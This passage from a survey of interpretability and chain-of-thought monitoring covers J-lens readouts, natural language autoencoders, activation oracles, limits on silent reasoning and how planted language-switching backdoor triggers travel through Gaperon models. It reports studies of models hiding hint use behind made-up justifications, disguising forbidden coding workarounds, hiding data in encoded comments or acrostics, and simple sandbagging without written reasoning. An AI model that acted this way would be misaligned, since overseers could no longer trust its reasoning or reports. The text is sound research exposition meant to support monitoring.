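The same study found many computations that do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks, so finding a word there does not prove that the model is using it for the task.

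In another experiment, the model used information that did not appear in the readout. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model continued it and broke the lines at about the right column. The readout showed no numbers, and swapping the forties for the sixties did not change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. The model evidently had the count both times, but the count entered the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

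A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

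An unwanted behaviour might become as automatic as line-breaking. The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned processing goes through the J-space, and they say that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it. Backdoor training often repeats one response to one trigger many times, which seems like this kind of practice. However, line-breaking is weak evidence about sabotage, and the lens did show words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

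The basic J-lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to express, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token, though the researchers describe extensions for longer words and phrases. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, either because nothing there is in a form the model could put into words or because the lens cannot read it. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to write. Later layers also amplified some SAE features even more strongly than J-lens directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

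In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. In the original, some positions in the text contribute very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. The new method groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes how the Jacobians are computed and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. In the team's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than the original. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it cannot adapt to a context in which the same direction has an unusual effect.

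### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of tokens cannot express "the user is pretending to be a doctor", even if every word of that sentence is on the list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to produce whole descriptions instead. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

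A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model, the one under study. It receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation they want to explain. The verbalizer then writes a description, one token at a time. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation or the original text, and tries to produce the same activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

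L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's description of h

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Nobody knows what the correct descriptions are, so the method's main attraction is that it doesn't require them.

The researchers first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on an easier task, because training cannot start from two plain copies of the target. A language model has not been trained on inputs where one of its own middle-layer activations replaces a word, so the verbalizer at first writes nonsense. For the easier task, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut, and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to recover the activation from the summary.

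In each round of the main training, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring its output closer to the original activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. An additional penalty helps keep the text readable.

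The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the text gave enough evidence to infer it.

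To test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyming couplets from earlier Anthropic work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

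### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The rabbit description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Such inventions are common enough that the researchers advise reading for themes and repeated claims. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also found that the false details usually fit the subject. For example, on a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

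The training objective allows this because the loss only compares activations with each other, and no term checks the description against the facts. If the verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstructions and the loss would not change. The summaries at the start and the readability penalty make such a swap less likely, since both favour ordinary English. But neither checks whether individual statements are true, and an invented king may even help with reconstruction if his name leads the reconstructor to an activation close to the right one.

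As with SAEs, an autoencoder can score well and still leave out information that affects the model's answers. In the J-lens experiments, the readable part of an activation made up at most 10% of the variance but carried most of the effect on two-hop answers. An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance could in principle miss that part entirely.

Even counting the false statements is difficult, because researchers can't check a claim about the computation the way they can check a claim about the text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a description about dogs for an activation from a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the post doesn't call it false, because dogs might have had something to do with the underlying computation.

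*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes one possible fix, a method called AVPO. It first produces a text readout of the activation without reference to any question, then evaluates that readout in a separate stage. This makes it easier to see what a later answer is based on, but judging the readout still requires a standard.

Each NLA in the Anthropic work reads a single layer, from the middle of the network to fairly late in it. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach lists this dependence on the layer and the method's false claims among its main weaknesses. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the choice of layer is one reason their rhyme steering failed half the time, because the plan may have had its main effect at a different layer. A description of one activation also leaves out how the model arrived at it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of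 transformer layers*, Hao proposes a "natural language transcoder" that would take the output of one layer and explain how the network turned it into the output of a later one. Hao's work is at an early stage.

Available compute limits how much of a model's internal activity anyone can read. Once J(ℓ) has been computed, a J-lens readout needs only a couple of matrix multiplications, but an NLA runs a model of the target's size for every token it writes. If each description is 200 tokens long, describing every position of a 1,000-token conversation at one layer takes 200,000 forward passes. An auditor who reads only selected positions avoids most of that computation but may miss an important position.

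### Activation oracles

Researchers don't choose what an NLA mentions, but they can ask about something specific with activation oracles, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025).

The idea builds on a method called LatentQA. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers give the target model a prompt that sets up a known attribute, such as a goal or a persona, and record its activations. They pair each recording with a question about the attribute and the correct answer, then train another model to answer such questions from the activations.

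An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trained weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Researchers write a question in ordinary language and reserve some positions in the prompt for activations from the target. The oracle takes both as input and generates an answer. The standard training set combines the LatentQA conversations, a range of yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the text before or after the place where the activations came from. This exercise needs no human labels because the surrounding text supplies the answers.

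Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models. They used about a million examples, with activations taken from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the network. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. An oracle can also read fine-tuned versions of its target model without further training. This makes oracles convenient for audits, where they have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model.

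An oracle's answer can depend on how the question is asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model represents its situation as a test by asking an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". The study averaged results across both orders of the options, in case the oracle tended to choose whichever it had read last. It also used activations from three different depths.

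The larger difficulty is knowing where an answer came from. An activation contains much information about the text that produced it. If someone asks whether the target has registered that a user is angry, the oracle might partly reconstruct the user's message and infer the anger from that. It could then correctly answer "yes" even if the target had not registered the anger. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper improves the training, partly by using a better set of conversations and activations from several layers and positions at once. Barez and colleagues add that an oracle trained on too little variety may memorise superficial links between activations and answers, so good answers alone do not show that it has read the activations faithfully.

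An oracle may also fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle had a blind spot for deception, its answer that it found no sign of deception would be very weak evidence that there was none.

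*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence steered oracles state in words gives almost no information about whether their answers are right. It also cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those on which enough samples agree should remove random inventions, but it would not catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

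Two tools that read the same activation can also describe it differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a game in which monitors read a description of an activation and picked the true account from among alternatives. Monitors did somewhat better with an NLA's explanation than with an oracle's answer to a generic request. The explanation and the answer shared fewer than half of their concepts. Both could be right about different parts of the activation, but an auditor could not treat one as confirming the other.

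### The argument from linguistic illegibility

Better training might reduce the rate of inventions and blind spots. A more general objection is that natural language is the wrong medium for guarantees. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (September 2026), Mickens argues that no language-based reading of a model can be fully sound. In computer security, a check is sound if it never clears a system that has the fault it tests for. The paper cites several lines of evidence that neither a model's written output nor the linguistic features researchers extract from its internals reliably show what it computes.

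An activation of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits for each, can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ different values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Huge numbers of different activations must therefore share the same description, so Mahran's result about instruments that lose information applies. The J-lens's complete list of scores could preserve almost everything, since a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, but information is lost when a person looks at only the top 10 or 25 words.

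This count does not prove that descriptions leave out anything important. Most differences between activations may have no effect on behaviour, just as two photographs of the same page can differ in every pixel and contain the same text. A description would be good enough if it preserved every difference that could lead to the behaviour in question. Nobody has shown that any current tool does this, and the J-lens failed to do it in the line-breaking experiment, where the model's count affected the output but did not appear in the readout.

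*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a related argument about concepts. An NLA or the J-lens can reveal a familiar idea that a model has left unsaid, but a model may also draw internal distinctions for which people have no equivalent idea. It could report everything relevant about such a distinction, including which inputs activate it and what happens when someone changes it, without providing a translation. That might be enough for some safety purposes. If researchers found that an unnamed direction makes a model write insecure code, they could remove the direction without naming it. However, a tool that produces words is unlikely to lead them to that direction in the first place.

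Most people who use these tools accept that they are unsound and defend them as a source of hypotheses. The best example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case it replied in Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt was an obvious possible cause, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. They suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In four more transcripts, with other languages, the descriptions also mentioned the language well before the model began to use it.

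This led them to look at the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with replies still in the original language. Whether the descriptions were accurate in every detail no longer mattered much, because anyone could inspect the faulty data. Dubach likewise argues that audits in general need independent validation before even a theme that recurs across many descriptions counts as a finding. He also warns against rewarding models for activations that produce harmless-looking descriptions, since that would encourage activations that satisfy the reader and make the tool less useful for audits.

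Independent checks of this kind need a hypothesis. The Russian descriptions predicted something the researchers could look up. If a model had a backdoor that the descriptions never mentioned, they would give an auditor no reason to look for it.

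## Reasoning that the model does not write down

Translation tools can miss an unwritten step, but the design of a standard transformer limits how many such steps the model can take in a row before it has to write something. This limit applies whether or not anyone can read the activations, and it is the main reason to expect a model that solves a hard problem to write some of its reasoning in its chain of thought.

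### Why long chains of steps pass through the text

To produce a token, a model with 80 layers runs the text through them in order. If each layer counts as one step, a computation in which every step needs the result of the previous one can be at most 80 steps long. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because information within the activations moves only from lower layers to higher ones. For example, attention at layer 30 can use what the first 29 layers computed at earlier token positions, but not what layer 60 computed there.

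Writing a token creates a route back down, because the next forward pass takes the token in at the bottom of the network and all 80 layers can work on it. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens:

longest chain within the activations = L = 80

longest chain through the text = L × T = 80 × 1,000 = 80,000

The longer chain has to pass through the text 999 times, each time through a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token can carry at most 15.6 bits of information, whereas an activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. The model can still retrieve earlier activations through attention, but only layers 71 to 80 of later passes can use a result from layer 70, unless the model writes it down.

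A problem can take fewer steps than it seems to. A network can add up 1,000 numbers in 10 rounds, instead of 999 successive additions, by adding them in pairs and then repeatedly adding the results in pairs. Following ten links in a list takes four rounds if the network first works out where every two-link jump leads and then keeps doubling the length of the jumps. A memorised result can replace a calculation. For other problems, such as applying a cryptographic scrambling function 1,000 times in succession, nobody knows a comparable shortcut. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of layers which problems a model can solve without writing down steps, and have to measure it.

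### Filler tokens

A written token extends the chain of serial computation only if its content depends on what the model has computed. Suppose a model with 80 layers has to write 1,000 dots before it answers. These filler tokens are fixed in advance, so they carry no results back to the first layer, and the longest chain is still 80 steps. They do add parallel computation, because the model runs its 80 layers at every dot, for a total of 80,000 layer computations, and the final position can collect their results through attention.

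In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that meaningless text can support useful hidden computation. They trained small transformers on tasks such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero, which a network can do by checking many combinations at once. When the models produced a string of dots before answering, they solved cases that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The models learned to use the dots only with difficulty, and needed training examples that spelled out the parallel work. The experiment did not show that ordinary training leads to such hidden computation.

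The words of an ordinary chain of thought could play the same role as the dots. Even if a monitor reads a long text and finds it harmless, the network may have done other computation at those positions.

### Loops and latent reasoning

Some newer architectures weaken or remove the limit on serial depth. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If the 80-layer model repeated its middle 40 layers r times, the longest silent chain would be:

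depth = 40 + 40r

An 80-layer model can perform more steps in sequence, with the same weights and no extra text, by repeating a block of 40 layers. Running the block once gives the original 80 steps, running it twice gives 120, and running it a hundred times gives 4,040. A latent-reasoning model, such as the Coconut system that researchers at Meta described in 2024, feeds its final activation back to the first layer in place of a token. A thousand such rounds through all 80 layers would allow a chain of 80,000 steps with no text for a monitor to read, and each round could pass on a whole activation instead of the 15.6 bits in a token.

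draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is reportedly a looped transformer. Its serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so any looping must be modest. Sebastian Raschka, who writes explainers on machine learning, considers it an open question whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought. The written-reasoning argument had always depended on developers' choices about architecture, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers in 2025 to consider how their choices would affect monitoring.

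### The hint experiment

The limit on depth doesn't force a model to write down steps that it can carry out internally. In April 2025 Anthropic tested whether models disclose such steps, using its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for instance by reordering the options in multiple-choice examples, and found that the models' explanations could systematically misrepresent the reason for an answer.

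The Anthropic researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or invented metadata that contained an answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A. Some of the hints were deliberately wrong. After checking that the hint had influenced the answer, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought:

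faithfulness = answers that used the hint and mentioned it / answers that used the hint

Claude's average faithfulness score was 25% and R1's was 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude scored 41% and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions.

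The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming, rewarding only correct results, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite further training.

In a further experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead. For example, a model asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and given a hint pointing to fish, might write at length about the dangers of fish without mentioning the hint.

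To use a hint, the model only has to notice a letter and choose it, which fits easily into one forward pass. The results are good evidence that models leave out influences they don't need to write about, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could hide a long calculation. Anthropic makes the same point, noting that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought and that harder tasks might force a model to reveal its real reasoning.

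### Omission, justification and encoding

Everything in a model's written reasoning may be true even when it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Researchers can detect such an omission by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes, but only if they already suspect what the missing influence is.

The essay about fish is an after-the-fact justification, which means the reasons it gives did not produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is another example. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error can expose such a justification, because if the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend on the text. This test is less informative when the model needs part of the text and has made up the rest.

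With encoded meaning, the model depends on the text, but the words carry information that a human reader would not see. If a model could choose between two equally natural words once every ten tokens, 1,000 tokens of normal-looking prose could carry 100 bits, or about twelve characters. The serial-depth argument does not rule this out, because the hidden steps pass through the text. Paraphrasing gives some protection. If another model rewords the reasoning and the first model's accuracy drops, the first model was relying partly on the exact wording.

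### How much models can do silently

The UK's AI Security Institute measures silent reasoning with problems from mathematics competitions. A model has to answer without writing any steps, and the Institute estimates its time horizon, which is the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that the model gets right half the time. Estimates of this kind usually come from fitting a curve such as:

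P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to solve a problem, t₅₀ is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as problems get longer. A model that solved 80% of five-minute problems and 20% of 80-minute problems would have a horizon of 20 minutes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, includes an early measurement by the Institute that gave Astra a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which could have inflated its figure. In December, the Institute published a report by Taylor and colleagues that estimated Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for the models it had tested before, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. The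 human times are those of students who are strong at competition mathematics. In both comparisons, Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times the earlier figure.

The 40 minutes is how long the problems take a student, not how long any process in the network runs. Students spend much of that time on arithmetic, false starts and trying to remember theorems, and a model may do these quickly or skip them. A long horizon in competition mathematics therefore doesn't mean that Astra can plan whatever a person could plan in 40 minutes without writing it down.

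Informal tests by Rohan Subramani show how uneven the ability is. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that require several facts in sequence, and told the models to give the answer as their very first token. He ran every prompt at least 20 times on each model, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens every time. In one series, the model had to go from a city to its international airport, from the airport to the inventor whose name it bears, and from the number of letters in his surname to the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the city harder to identify:

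| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river flowing through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps of factual recall when at least one involves a fairly obscure fact, and that Sol can manage two or three. Neither model decoded a message in a cipher that it had to work out from one example. Subramani had suspected that contamination explained Astra's long horizon in mathematics, but he made up many of the questions himself and no longer thinks this likely. He also points out that Astra often failed questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Astra's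 horizon in mathematics is evidently a poor guide to how well it handles chains of factual recall.

### Why silent reasoning is improving

Better text prediction seems to be a large part of the explanation. Developers measure it by perplexity, which they calculate from the probabilities a model gives to the N tokens that actually follow in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

OpenAI found a link between silent reasoning and the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model before any training in how to behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also help. draganover also collects evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and later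 silent ability, and calls on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models. Other things also change from one generation of models to the next, so a correlation between models can't establish how much of the improvement is caused by lower perplexity.

The connection plausibly arises because training text is full of answers given without working, such as the solutions at the back of a textbook. A network can predict those answers better if it does the calculation in its layers. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the side effect, because they want this stage of training to make the network good at predicting text.

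Subramani argues that Astra's sudden jump must come from some specific mechanism that lets the model retrieve and combine more facts in one pass. OpenAI attributes the jump to greater intelligence and not to looping, but he finds that explanation unsatisfying. He suspects the loops, even though they add little depth. An ordinary transformer might identify the airport only after passing the layers that store the inventor's name. A second run through the same layers would give the model another chance to retrieve the name, and it could carry forward much more information than one written token holds. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing similar models with and without loops.

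### Monitoring the newest models

A monitor can also do badly because a model writes less, or writes something less informative, even if the model could not have hidden anything. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol answer questions about what another model had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. Sol saw either the chain of thought, the actions and final outputs, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears:

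g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that caught 90% of real cases and cleared 80% of innocent ones would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so written reasoning is still useful evidence. But Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often than Sol. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

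It remained in two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. In both, a change the experimenters made to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. This resembles the hint experiment from 17 months earlier. In the health test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. A monitor that saw only the outputs therefore did better than before, an improvement that reading the chain of thought alone would have missed.

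On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often presented a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organising the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with motivated reasoning but not necessarily deliberate concealment. Higher monitorability scores can also mislead. In one test, Astra's actions were easier to monitor partly because it hid confidential figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol had used acrostics and image captions.

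OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this would presumably struggle to hide anything in that reasoning. In March 2026 the company found reassurance in its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September that reassurance was largely gone, because Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control was weaker in longer chains of thought. OpenAI later found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can both increase it.

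In one example, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to reason about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This shows that a correct answer can follow unrelated text, but it doesn't show much silent reasoning, because a question like this may take only a single act of recall.

The AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Some would probably make sense to someone with the right context. The Institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of a long task. Outside testers may receive only summaries of the reasoning, and on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

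Some of this may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain of thought C. If half of a model's responses are unsafe, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A chain of thought that lets a reader predict which responses are unsafe with 90% accuracy reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so it supplies about 0.53 bits of information. The training uses no monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. It helped in all three models whose written reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models they had not altered.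 But a good justification predicts an answer as well as the real reason does, so the story about carrying the 1, which leads to 95, would get full marks on this measure.

### Whether hard tasks force reasoning onto the page

Many researchers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring accept that models leave out some of their reasoning. They argue that a model must write out any step it cannot take silently, so the most dangerous plans, which are presumably complicated, would have to appear in the text. Astra provides some support for this, since OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated prose. When the company told Astra to work secretly on mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, a monitor with access to the whole record always detected this. The results on Subramani's longer questions and the cipher also show that silent reasoning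 is limited.

The measurements weaken the argument because they show that limit has risen. A monitor could once count on seeing the work behind any problem harder than a six-minute competition mathematics problem. The threshold is now about 40 minutes, and most of the increase came in one generation of models. Developers could raise it much further by using looping more heavily.

The argument also needs the incriminating step itself to be hard, which is easy to confuse with the whole task being hard. A model may need 30,000 tokens of reasoning to build a piece of software, but deciding to leave a flaw in it could be as simple as using a hint. The model would not have to write the decision down to keep it, because later passes can read the earlier activations or reach the same decision again. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, takes about zero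 to three hops. He expects sandbagging that survives determined attempts to detect it to take considerably more, and escaping from a developer's control to take a great many. If these guesses are right, Astra can already do simple sandbagging without writing down its reasoning, but written reasoning may still expose the more elaborate behaviors.

None of this shows how often Astra hides anything in normal use. The Institute measured abilities that could help a model evade monitors, but it did not test whether Astra evades them. It also made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

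Ruling out silent reasoning on a given task requires an upper limit on what the model can do without writing, and testing alone can't establish one. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can take, but nobody knows how to determine the hardest plan that a trained network could fit into, say, 80 steps.

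## What a known trigger does inside a model

Running a backdoor takes much less hidden computation than solving a competition problem. The model only has to recognise a phrase and change what it writes next, and it can easily do both in one forward pass. Researchers can trace how this happens if they already know the trigger. Auditors have a much harder job because they don't know it.

Much of the detailed work uses Gaperon, a family of open English and French language models from the French research institute Inria. The models have about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *Gaperon*) planted two harmless triggers in the training text, each of three Latin words. The models continue English text in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". If the first phrase follows the words "large volumes", for example,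 the model might go on with "de données" instead of "of data".

The team wrote 25,600 examples for each trigger and used each example once. In the 8B model, trigger text made up about one in four million training tokens, which was enough for the triggers to work. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time and the German one 98.3%. Both worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and about 99% in the largest.

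### From the Latin phrase to French words

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The first run contains the real trigger and leans towards French. In the second, noise replaces the trigger's embeddings, so the model leans towards English. The researchers then repeat the second run with one activation from the first and measure how far the output moves back towards French:

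recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

LD is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. Its median was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that raised LD from −0.9 to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens from their separate positions into the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token. Many heads contribute to this, with none accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the ten strongest together accounting for 20–25%.

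The trigger usually still works when its words are rearranged, but scrambling its nine tokens usually breaks it. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The model therefore has several working triggers that nobody planted, so even the people who wrote the poisoned examples did not have a full list.

The trigger's signal stays at the last position in the residual stream from layer 8 to layer 30. Probes trained at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences, recognised natural French throughout the network. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations in layers 17 to 26 as English, although the model was about to write French. The signal was still present, since replacing the activation at that position, at any layer tested, almost completely removed the trigger's effect.

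Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a detour through a subspace orthogonal to the model's ordinary French–English direction, meaning that movement in one does not register in the other. However, they also report that in layers 16 to 29 the French–English direction varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The safer conclusion is that a probe for ordinary French can miss a signal that is about to produce French.

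The last layer turns the signal into words, and its MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes about 22% on average, but the figure varies widely between prompts, and the researchers could not determine what that layer does.

The whole route passes through one position, but so does the rest of the information the model needs for its next word. Corrupting that position stopped the trigger but could also make the model produce nonsense, so blocking it is not an easy defence.

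### Borrowed language components

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the backdoor has its own components inside the model. They compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length and ranked attention heads by how much each helped produce the right French or German token. They then made a second ranking without triggers, by comparing text with a French, German, Italian or Spanish context to text with an English context.

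To compare the top ten heads in two rankings, they used the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = heads in both lists / heads in either list

In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two lists of ten heads with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads, so poisoning does not seem to have created them.

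Ablating the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have backup mechanisms for French because they trained on so much of it. The causal evidence for reuse is therefore stronger for German than for French.

The reuse is also only partial, since at least four of the ten heads in each trigger list are missing from the matching language list. Together with the work by Kulumba and colleagues, this suggests that a trigger takes its own path through the middle of the network and joins the ordinary language components later. A defence that looks for strange components could then overlook the ones that produce the French, because the model uses them routinely.

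### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

An SAE might separate the trigger's signal from everything else at the last position, letting researchers remove the backdoor without damaging the model. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 8B model and the smallest one, which the paper calls 1B, using SAEs trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

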